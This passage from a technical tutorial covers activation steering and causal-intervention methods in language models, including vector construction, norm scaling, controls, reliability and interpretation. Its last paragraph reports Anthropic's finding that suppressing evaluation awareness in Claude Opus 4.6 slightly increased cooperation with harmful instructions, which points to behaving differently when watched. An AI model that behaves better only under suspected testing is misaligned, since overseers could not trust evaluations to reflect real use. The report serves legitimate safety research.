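| Carried 1, Gemma-2 2B | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |

DAS did best in most comparisons. Mueller and colleagues did not find this surprising, because DAS is the only one of these methods that builds its directions to fit the causal model. Autoencoder features were generally no better than the vector's individual entries, although training an autoencoder takes much more work.

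The 100% score for copying the whole vector is easy to reach once the answer letter has reached the last token, because copying everything there transfers the letter along with anything else the vector holds. The city task is harder to pass this way, and copying the whole vector scored only 45% to 53% on it, on average, across the two models tested.

Mueller and colleagues report chance-level results for the carry variable in Gemma and only faint signs of success in Llama. These models may add without a carry variable, or they may store it in a non-linear form that none of the five methods can isolate. The low scores are evidence against a linear carry variable at the two tokens tested, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the model.

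The benchmark also covers the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, which carry both the repeated name and its position. For this task, it scores methods by the squared error between the predicted and actual logit differences, so lower is better. Assigning each variable to whole heads gave errors of 2.82 for the name and 2.45 for the position. DAS reduced these to 2.08 and 2.20, so the two variables are not cleanly separated by head.

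*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the same benchmark. One team entered this part of the competition, with two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions. In Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler extension raised average accuracy from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to 84% for its continent, but made no real difference for the carry (53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS). The more complex extension, which passes the features through a small neural network during training, did about as well.

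The gains are large, but the city results cannot show whether the new methods found more of what the model uses or learned some of the task themselves. Arad and colleagues raise the same concern and call for more controls. Repeating the experiment on a Llama model with random weights would be a good first control.

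## Running an activation steering experiment

When a researcher copies a value from another run, the source prompt determines how far the activation moves. In activation steering, the researcher chooses both the direction and the distance. Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. Write two contrasting sets of prompts, such as warm and cold film reviews.
2. Record the activations on both sets and subtract one average from the other.
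3. Choose a layer, token positions and a strength on validation data.
4. Steer the model on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Score the outputs for the intended change and for side effects.

### Making a vector from contrasting prompts

The two sets should differ only in the trait under study, because the vector picks up everything that differs between them on average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions, each followed by either the answer that shows a trait or the one that does not. Their vector at a given layer was

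*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*a*(*x*, *y*₊) − *a*(*x*, *y*₋)]

where *a*(*x*, *y*) is the residual-stream activation at the answer token when answer *y* follows question *x*, and the sum runs over *n* questions. They randomised whether A or B stood for the trait. Otherwise the vector would partly encode the difference between the two letters.

Traits that show up only in longer text need a different set-up. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied persona traits with a procedure from Chen and colleagues. For a trait such as humour, researchers combine 20 questions with five instructions that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite, then sample ten responses to each combination, giving 1,000 responses of each kind. A second language model judges the responses, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. They keep another 20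 questions for testing.

### Vectors from probes and sparse autoencoders

A researcher can also add a linear probe's weight vector to the activations. But the probe is trained to separate two classes, and the vector that separates them best can steer the model poorly, as the experiment with conflicting instructions showed.

A third source is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active parts. It computes

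*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list *f* is much longer than *h*, and training rewards *ĥ* for matching *h* while penalising the use of many non-zero entries in *f*. Each entry is called a feature, and the matching column of *W*₂ is its direction. A language model usually labels the features by looking at text that activates them. To steer, the researcher finds a feature with a suitable label and adds its column.

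| Source of the vector | What it needs | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | Contrasting prompts | Includes any other difference between the two sets |
| Probe weights | Labelled examples | Separates the classes well but has little effect on the output |
| Autoencoder feature | A trained autoencoder and labels for its features | No single feature matches the concept, or the label is wrong |

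Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, looked for a feature that tracks whether an answer is correct. None of the 24,576 features in a GPT-2 Small autoencoder explained as much as 6% of the variation, while linear probes explained over 35%. The comparison may favour the probes, because the autoencoder read layer 6 and correctness is easiest to read at layer 11.

A steering vector can change only some entries of an activation. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered single entries of one attention head's output in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering one entry raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while two methods for steering the whole head reached 71.6% and 73.7%. Some of that entry's lead may be luck, since it was the best of about 32 tried.

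### Stating the strength relative to the activation norm

The basic steering step is *h* ← *h* + α*v*. A value such as α = 30 can only be interpreted relative to the norms of *v* and *h*. The norm ‖*h*‖ is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Activation norms tend to grow with depth and differ between models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports an average norm of 31 at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B and 126 at layer 3 of Gemma-2-9B. A change of length 30 would be about as large as the activation in the first case and a quarter of its size in the second.

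*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the strength as a fraction of the activation's own norm:

*h* ← *h* + α‖*h*‖*v̂*, with *v̂* = *v*/‖*v*‖

Here α = 0.1 means a change one-tenth as long as the activation, at any layer of any model. Other studies use the layer's average norm instead of each token's own norm. Either choice works if researchers report which one they used.

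As a worked example, suppose that an activation has three entries instead of thousands, and that the researcher has two pairs of film reviews:

| | Warm review | Cold review | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1 | (5, 6, 7) | (1, 3, 7) | (4, 3, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 7, 6) | (2, 2, 6) | (2, 5, 0) |
| Average | (4.5, 6.5, 6.5) | (1.5, 2.5, 6.5) | (3, 4, 0) |

The steering vector (3, 4, 0) has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5, so *v̂* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new prompt gives the activation *h* = (0, 6, 8), with a norm of 10. Steering it at 20% gives

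(0, 6, 8) + 0.2 × 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 7.6, 8)

The activation now extends 6.8 along *v̂*, up from *v̂* · *h* = 4.8. To project the direction out instead, the researcher subtracts all 4.8:

*h* − (*v̂* · *h*)*v̂* = (0, 6, 8) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−2.88, 2.16, 8)

Projection has no coefficient to set, but it can still change an activation substantially. Here it moves the activation by 48% of its norm, more than twice as far as steering did.

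The step size can also be compared with the gap between the two averages. The gap is 5 in this example, so a step of 2 covers 40% of the distance from a typical cold review to a typical warm one. Tan and colleagues' multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5, are on this scale because they multiply the original *v* and not *v̂*. Both figures are worth reporting, since the norm suggests how disruptive a change is and the gap shows how it compares with ordinary differences between prompts.

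### Choosing the layer, positions and coefficient

Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to make the vector, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. They tried every layer on the validation data. The best layer hardly changed between datasets, so they used layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat for all datasets. Researchers who take the shortcut of choosing the layer where a probe detects the trait best should still test steering at that layer on validation data.

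Studies differ in which tokens they steer. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt, whereas Cho and colleagues steered every token while the model wrote its answer. Heyman and Vandeputte found little difference between steering the question and response together and steering the response alone. They also found that a written instruction changes the activations of some tokens a lot and others hardly at all, unlike a fixed steering vector, which pushes every token equally.

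The trait score alone isn't enough to choose the steering strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on many personas. Trait expression peaked at moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero as the coefficient increased. A minority of traits, mostly related to style or formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, build this trade-off into the score. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts for each layer and model tested. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (*c*), how well it follows the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

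3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so steering that ruins the text gets no credit. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on another five. Five instructions are too few for a reliable result on one concept, but the average over 500 concepts is more stable.

Steering can degrade the output of larger models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that applying an honesty or compassion vector uniformly in Qwen3.6-27B made the text less coherent as the coefficient rose. Two methods that moved the activations less gave more controlled results.

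Part of the damage may depend on the activation's length after steering. The step in the film-review example turned *h* by about 9° and lengthened it from 10 to 11.1. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separated the effects of angle and length. With the angle fixed, changing the length had little effect on task performance but a large effect on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model. When the angle was large, longer activations gave lower perplexity. A researcher who sees the text break down could therefore check the length before concluding that the direction caused the problem.

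### Controls

A change in the output could come from the intended concept or simply from disturbing the model. The controls below help to tell these apart:

| Control | What to run | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors | Many random directions with the same norm | They move the score nearly as far |
| Unrelated concept | A vector made the same way for, say, formal writing | It moves the score as far |
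| Reversed sign | −*v* at the same strengths | Both signs move the score the same way |
| Dose–response curve | Several strengths on both sides of zero | The score jumps around instead of rising steadily |
| Fluency | Coherence ratings or perplexity at each strength | The effect appears only when the text breaks down |
| Unrelated abilities | Arithmetic or general knowledge questions | Accuracy drops as the trait appears |

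Random vectors are the most common control, and Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested how much this control establishes in *SteerCheck*. They steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The vector raised the score for the better answer by 4.23, and reversing it lowered the score by 3.90. None of 320 random directions raised the score as much as the real vector, but on average they raised it by 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. That average would be close to zero if the effects of random directions cancelled out, so part of the real vector's effect seems to come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

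Outperforming random vectors is also a fairly weak test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, with a cosine similarity close to 0 (identical directions have 1). Luo and colleagues found that directions with a similarity of only about 0.3 produced 73% of the full effect. The test therefore shows that the direction matters, but not that this vector is the right one.

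A stricter control reuses the same prompt pairs but randomly switches which member of each pair counts as positive. Four of the 320 vectors made this way outperformed the real one. All four pointed in largely the same direction as the real vector, with similarities of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were poor examples of a vector without the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities alongside the result.

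Vectors of equal norm can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This comparison is fairer than matching norms but takes extra runs for every control vector, so matching norms is a reasonable minimum.

Some traits need their own control. Luo and colleagues tested whether steering made models more accurate or just more likely to disagree with the user. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who had the fact wrong and one with a user who had it right. They used two models and two ways of scoring answers, and steering improved results in all four combinations when the user was wrong but worsened them in three when the user was right. If they had tested only the prompts with a mistaken user, steering would have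 appeared to work in all four.

The scoring method can also change the result. When people rated free-form answers instead, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state correct facts 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and no less often when the user was right, but Qwen improved little. Luo and colleagues did not rely on an automatic judge because it agreed too poorly with the human raters. Before trusting a language model as a judge, researchers should compare its ratings with people's on a sample of steered outputs, including some broken ones.

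### A correctness direction in six models

Cho and colleagues tested their correctness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on right and wrong answers to the first 200 questions and used its weights as the steering vector for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They steered layer 20 while the model answered the other 617 questions, at 20 strengths from −5 to +5. Each unit was 5% of the average activation norm, so the largest change was 25% of that norm.

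The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at −5 and 52% at +5. The reported effect of +9.1 points is the swing between the two extremes, and the gain over the unsteered model is only about 4 points. Still, errors fell steadily as the strength rose, and the control directions had almost no effect. The other five models used a similar direction from a related method, and the table shows the swing for each model in percentage points, with positive numbers for fewer errors at +5:

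| Model | Learned direction | Random | Orthogonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

Cho and colleagues have uneven evidence for their claim that the other models replicate the pattern. If the two extremes are treated as separate samples, as in their significance test, each swing has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and only the three largest swings are more than twice that. In Gemma, both controls changed the error rate more than the learned direction did, though with the opposite sign.

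The two controls are also nearly the same vector. The orthogonal control is the random direction minus its component along the learned direction, and in thousands of dimensions that component is tiny. Testing many random directions, like the 320 in *SteerCheck*, would give a much better estimate of the effects that arise by chance.

The scoring method counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the reference right answers than with the wrong ones, so a change in wording could be scored as a change in truthfulness. On a separate set of 300 answers, its scores often differed from those of a language model judge.

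Two other tests in the paper provide weaker evidence about the model than steering does. In the first, Cho and colleagues projected the direction out, and a probe could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This shows that the probe depends on the direction, but not that the model does. Elazar and colleagues, by contrast, measured BERT's own word predictions after deleting a property. In the second test, Cho and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to saved activations, aiming to change a classifier's prediction rather than the model's answer.

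### A steering test that settled nothing

Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. The average activations of the two versions gave a "dishonesty" direction, which she added to the honest version. The strengths were 1 and 2 times the average activation norm, in both directions, with 60 questions per condition. These are some of the error rates, in percent:

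| Model and layer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 1 | 55 | 78 | 53 | 80 | 80 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 3 | 58 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 2 | 57 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Pythia-1.4B, layer 23 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 48 | 55 |

No model shows a steady rise from left to right. In Llama, steering by one norm in either direction raised errors to about 80%, which looks more like damage than a change in honesty. Most other differences are small compared with the standard error of about 6.5 points for each rate. Zolfaghari read five answers per condition and found that steered models often repeated the same few characters. The automatic score measured how close each answer was in meaning to reference answers, which is meaningless when the answer is gibberish. She drew no conclusion for or against a causal effect.

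The smallest strength Zolfaghari tested was four times the largest in Cho and colleagues' experiment, so the useful range may lie in the untested gap between 0 and 1. An earlier pilot with a fixed coefficient had the opposite problem, with no effect in two of seven runs.

The direction itself may have been a poor one. It separated the two versions almost perfectly on the original questions, but its score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on similar questions that had been reworded, where 0.5 is chance. A probe could also distinguish almost perfectly between two models trained on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. The direction it used was mostly different, but the result shows that comparing two fine-tuned models can pick up traces of the training itself.

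### How reliable steering is

Steering can backfire on some prompts even when its average effect is positive. If it adds 3 to the score on 60% of prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest, the average change is still +1. Tan and colleagues checked for this across 40 datasets by fitting a line through each prompt's scores at seven steering strengths. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that prompt. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts had a negative slope.

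Some of the variation came from the question format. Vectors generally worked better when the answer showing the trait was "Yes" than when it was "No". They also often worked better when that answer had a particular letter, A in some datasets and B in others. These differences appeared even though the training data was balanced. Vectors usually carried over to new system prompts and user instructions, but with weaker effects on average.

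*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the activation differences for individual prompt pairs point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations form clearly separate groups. Researchers can check both conditions before steering, using activations they already have.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts the prompts on which steering failed into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the activation already pointed away from the steering direction before steering. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, but the model might instead encode it along another direction. Another 10% to 27% of failures came from places in the model where small changes have chaotic effects.

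For controlling output, prompting was clearly better than steering in AxBench. The table compares scores out of 2 at layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models, including a newer method from Heyman and Vandeputte:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained on example responses (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
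| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained steering at every layer, with a strength for each token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The last method learns to reproduce the changes that a written instruction makes to the activations, so its success depends partly on how well prompting works. It also made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant to the question. On persona traits in Llama-3.1-8B, with coherence held equal, it scored 96.4, compared with 95.7 for prompting and 30.2 for a mean-difference vector. Prompting was still clearly better for formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted, compared with 71.9% under the best steering method.

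The way a vector is made can matter more than the complexity of the intervention. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a single fixed vector at one layer of Gemma-2-9B to imitate prompting, and it scored 0.903, almost three times the score of the mean difference. The low score for autoencoder features may have a similar explanation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features using labelled data, and came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. A weak result from one vector is therefore poor evidence that a concept can't be steered, especially if the researcher has tried only one way of making the vector.

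## What a successful steering result does and does not show

Researchers often infer how a model works from steering results. For example, if adding a vector makes a model's answers more honest, they might conclude that the model must represent honesty along that vector.

A successful steering result can reasonably be taken as evidence that the model ordinarily uses the steered direction. Training shaped the later layers to respond to activations that earlier layers produce, not to vectors that a researcher adds afterwards. Suppose that a vector made from ordinary activations changes behaviour on new prompts, in the predicted way and in proportion to its strength, while random vectors of the same length have little effect. The simplest explanation is that later layers already use this direction for the same purpose.

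Steering can change a model's answer even when the explanation for why it works is wrong. A large enough steering vector can change the answer without setting the internal value that the model normally uses. A vector that seems to make the model favour an idea may only make it favour the letter that labels that idea in a multiple-choice question.

### An edit that the model computes from

The clearest positive evidence comes from a task where researchers know what the model should do with an edited value. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One version of the task works like turning and flipping a square card. A quarter-turn and then a flip leaves the card half a turn away from where a flip and then a quarter-turn leaves it. Part of the state depends only on which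 moves occurred, while a yes-or-no value, the hidden bit, also depends on their order. A second version updates the hidden bit by a different rule.

The researchers gave the model a correct record of the states so far. They then edited the layer 12 activation at the token for the current hidden bit, leaving the text unchanged. The edit shifted the activation, in 16 dimensions only, by the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values. If the model computes from this activation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so on 91% of prompts in the card version and 80% in the other version. Editing 16 random dimensions, or dimensions outside the chosen 16, had this effect on only about 2% of prompts.

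The right answer depends on the next move, and when the researchers kept the edit but changed the move, the model's answer changed with it. A push towards one fixed answer would therefore not explain these results. The researchers also copied in activations from real runs where the next hidden bit had come out differently. The model followed the move in its own prompt in 90% of these cases in the card version and 80% in the other version. In the rest, it gave the copied run's answer.

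The researchers call an editable value like this a register. They looked for a register in two other models, one with no training on the task and the other trained only on final answers. The edit did no better than chance in either, although a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly in all three models because the bit was printed at that token. Training on the written record seems to have created the register. The full result also held in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

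The result was weaker when Qwen wrote the record itself. Agreement was 90% in the card version, but in the second version it was 66%, below the 70% pass mark set in advance. The researchers also had to discard records that went wrong before the edit, including more than half of those in the second version.

One or two dimensions were enough to hold the register, but the number of connections that used it varied more. Ablating one attention connection removed 94% of the effect in the second version, while ablating any single connection in the card version removed at most 24%.

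### Steering that does not recreate the natural activation

The same researchers then used function vectors to test whether ordinary steering works like a register edit. A function vector is made by averaging the outputs of the attention heads that most improve performance on a task. In the second version of the state task, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new prompts, compared with 80% for the register edit. But the function vector was more than twice as long as the register edit, and the cosine similarity between them was 0.25. They were quite different changes at the point of intervention, though later layers might convert one into the other.

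The next test had Qwen2.5-7B change verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate words from English to Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples of words with their answers. The shuffled prompts used the same answers as the correct prompts but paired them with the wrong words. Adding a function vector at the last token of a shuffled prompt made the model favour the right answer.

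If the vector works by recreating the activation from the correct prompt, copying in that activation should work too. The vector should also still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two runs. The table gives the gain in preference for the right answer, relative to copying the correct run's last-token activations at the chosen layer and every later one:

| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
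| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural activations at all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, stretched to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

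Both predictions failed. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Llama, the task's own vector clearly outperformed every control, so the usual controls would have supported the claim that the direction was meaningful. In Qwen, another task's vector did at least as well as the correct one.

The heads that supplied the function vectors were in later layers than the ones where the researchers added the vectors. The one-layer copy may therefore have failed because, even in the correct run, the last token's activation contained little information about the task at that point. This would also explain why the natural difference was so small. The experiment shows that steering did not recreate the natural activation at that layer. The model could still represent the task in later layers, or at the tokens of the examples.

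The researchers also found no sign that the vector quickly created a lasting representation of the task. They added it at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. The task-specific effect remained only when they subtracted the vector late in the model.

The researchers tested only one task and one layer per model, so the results do not show how often effective steering fails to recreate the natural activation.

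### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering vector. For small changes, they approximate the effect of steering on the logits as

change in logits ≈ α*Jv*

where the matrix *J* records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If there is a vector *v*₀ for which *Jv*₀ = 0, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. So do *v* + 2*v*₀, *v* + 3*v*₀ and infinitely many others.

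For example, suppose an output rises by twice the change in the first entry plus the change in the second, and does not depend on the third. Adding the film-review vector (3, 4, 0) raises the output by 10, and so does adding (5, 0, 7), although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.35.

The proof assumes that some direction has no effect on the output. Language models usually have more tokens in their vocabulary than entries in an activation, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, and *v*₀ would be undetectable only if it had no effect on any prompt's output. The proof does not show that such a vector exists in a real model.

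Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, such as politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible effect. They also compared the mean-difference vector with the direction along which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the trait scores they produced were only 0.19 standard deviations apart.

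A small gap between two steered outputs could also mean that neither vector had much effect. The logits are a better check, and they do not support the claim that the two vectors are equivalent. In Qwen, steering moved the logits by 44 to 113 units, depending on the trait, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 41 to 118.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this second shift is smaller than the gap between steering with *v* and steering with a random vector. In Qwen, it was 0.67 to 0.73 times the gap. But if the logits were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would be about 0.71 (1/√2), close to Qwen's result, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either one is long. Llama's ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, as one would expect if the steering vector moves the logits more than a random vector does.

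Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most directions have no effect by counting those along which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts. But a direction along which activations never vary can still have a strong effect, as the fourth value did in the toy adding network. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect.

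The warning about uniqueness still holds, because other experiments support it better. The register edit and the function vector produced broadly similar behaviour despite pointing in different directions, and Luo and colleagues obtained most of a vector's effect from directions only loosely similar to it. A steering result can therefore support the claim that a direction affects honesty, but not the claim that it is the only direction that does.

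### Steering towards an answer or its letter

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions, where a vector can raise the score by making the model favour a letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this by keeping each vector fixed and changing which letter stood for which answer. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. They made the vectors with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.

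Consider a vector made to favour "expected". If A now stands for "expected", a vector that follows meaning should favour A, and one that follows letters should still favour C. The table gives the average effect across four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The scores are changes in log-likelihood:

| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect measured by original letter | Effect measured by meaning |
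| --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The letters clearly account for much of the effect, but probably not all of it. If a vector only raised one letter and lowered another by the same amount, the effects by meaning in the last two rows would be about −1.5. The actual values are closer to zero, so the vectors seem to also carry some meaning.

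The letter effect depended on where the vector came from. Gao and colleagues normally built the vector from activations just before the answer, after the model had read the options. When they took activations from the end of the scenario instead, before any letters had appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%. They also separated out the part of the original vector that most affects the choice between letters. That part made up 15% of the vector's squared length but kept 96% of the letter effect.

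Results varied by model and dataset. Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than letters in a larger test that also varied the row order and replaced the letters with other symbols. On a dataset that labels actions as bad, ok or good, steering followed meaning overall. On questions about how two sentences relate, three of the four models followed letters, and Qwen followed meaning.

Tan and colleagues randomised the letters when making their vectors, but the vectors still worked better for some letters, so randomising does not replace this kind of test.

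Steering can also affect a model's multiple-choice answers and its free responses differently. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama-2 chat models. A refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in free responses. A sycophancy vector clearly increased sycophancy in free responses but did not raise the multiple-choice score.

### Activations outside their normal range

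A steering vector 77 times as long as the natural difference probably takes activations well outside their normal range. Smaller interventions can also do this, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal value of (1, 0) with the vertical value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper also reports such divergence in practice with mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search.

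Divergence is harmless when it does not affect the computation under study. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix *W*, then adding a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0 leaves the result unchanged. Divergence is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the intervention changes only its size.

It can be misleading when it activates something that natural inputs never activate. The paper gives an example with a small network that has three internal units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero:

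| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered towards A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered towards A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The steering vector is the average A activation minus the average B activation. It changes both B answers to "A", so it works perfectly if judged only by behaviour. But it changes the first answer through unit 3, which the network doesn't use to recognise a natural A, and the second through unit 1, as might happen in an ordinary run.

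Steering can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the activity in unit 3 leaves the answer at "A" in some contexts and changes it to a third answer in others. Steering that looks harmless on one set of prompts therefore needs testing on other kinds.

The proposed remedy applies to methods such as distributed alignment search, which learn which directions to swap. After each swap, the activation should hold certain values of the variables. The researchers average natural activations that have those values and penalise the swap for ending up far from that average:

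total loss = behavioural loss + ε × distance from the natural average

In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small ε reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small artificial task, training on a version of the distance term alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 on the researchers' measure, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training.

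The remedy reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. It also requires labels for the variables and a swap that can be trained. A fixed steering vector has nothing to train, so researchers can instead report its length relative to the natural difference and test whether it still works when scaled to the length of that difference.

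### Anthropic's tests on its own models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic used steering as a causal test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the company's frontier models, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, such as "blissful" or "hostile". The vector for an emotion was the average activation on its stories minus the average over all the emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated features, they also removed from the vectors the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text.

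They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from a list of 64 activities, from formatting data to helping someone defraud elderly people, and calculated a preference score for each activity. Before any steering, activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

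For the causal test, the researchers steered the tokens of half the activities and left the other half unchanged as a control. They applied 35 of the vectors across several middle layers, each at half the average activation norm. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Unsteered scores ranged at least from 583 to 2,465. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely matched the earlier correlation between each vector and the model's preferences (*r* = 0.85).

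This is much stronger evidence than one vector that changes one behaviour. The vectors came from stories rather than choices, and the unsteered data predicted which would raise the scores and which would lower them. General damage from steering would not easily produce that pattern, since all the vectors had the same strength. A preference for one letter would not produce it either, because each pair of activities appeared in both orders.

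The evidence is weaker for 35 separate emotion concepts. Emotions differ largely in how pleasant they are, so a single pleasantness direction shared by all the vectors could probably account for much of the correlation. The steering strength was also twice the largest that Cho and colleagues used, and because it is given relative to the whole activation, it does not show how far activations normally vary along the "blissful" direction. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors are causally relevant to the preferences the model reports, and their results support this. They also say that these representations do not imply that the model feels anything.

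Anthropic has also used steering to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. This may mean that the model would behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it would do the same in real use.

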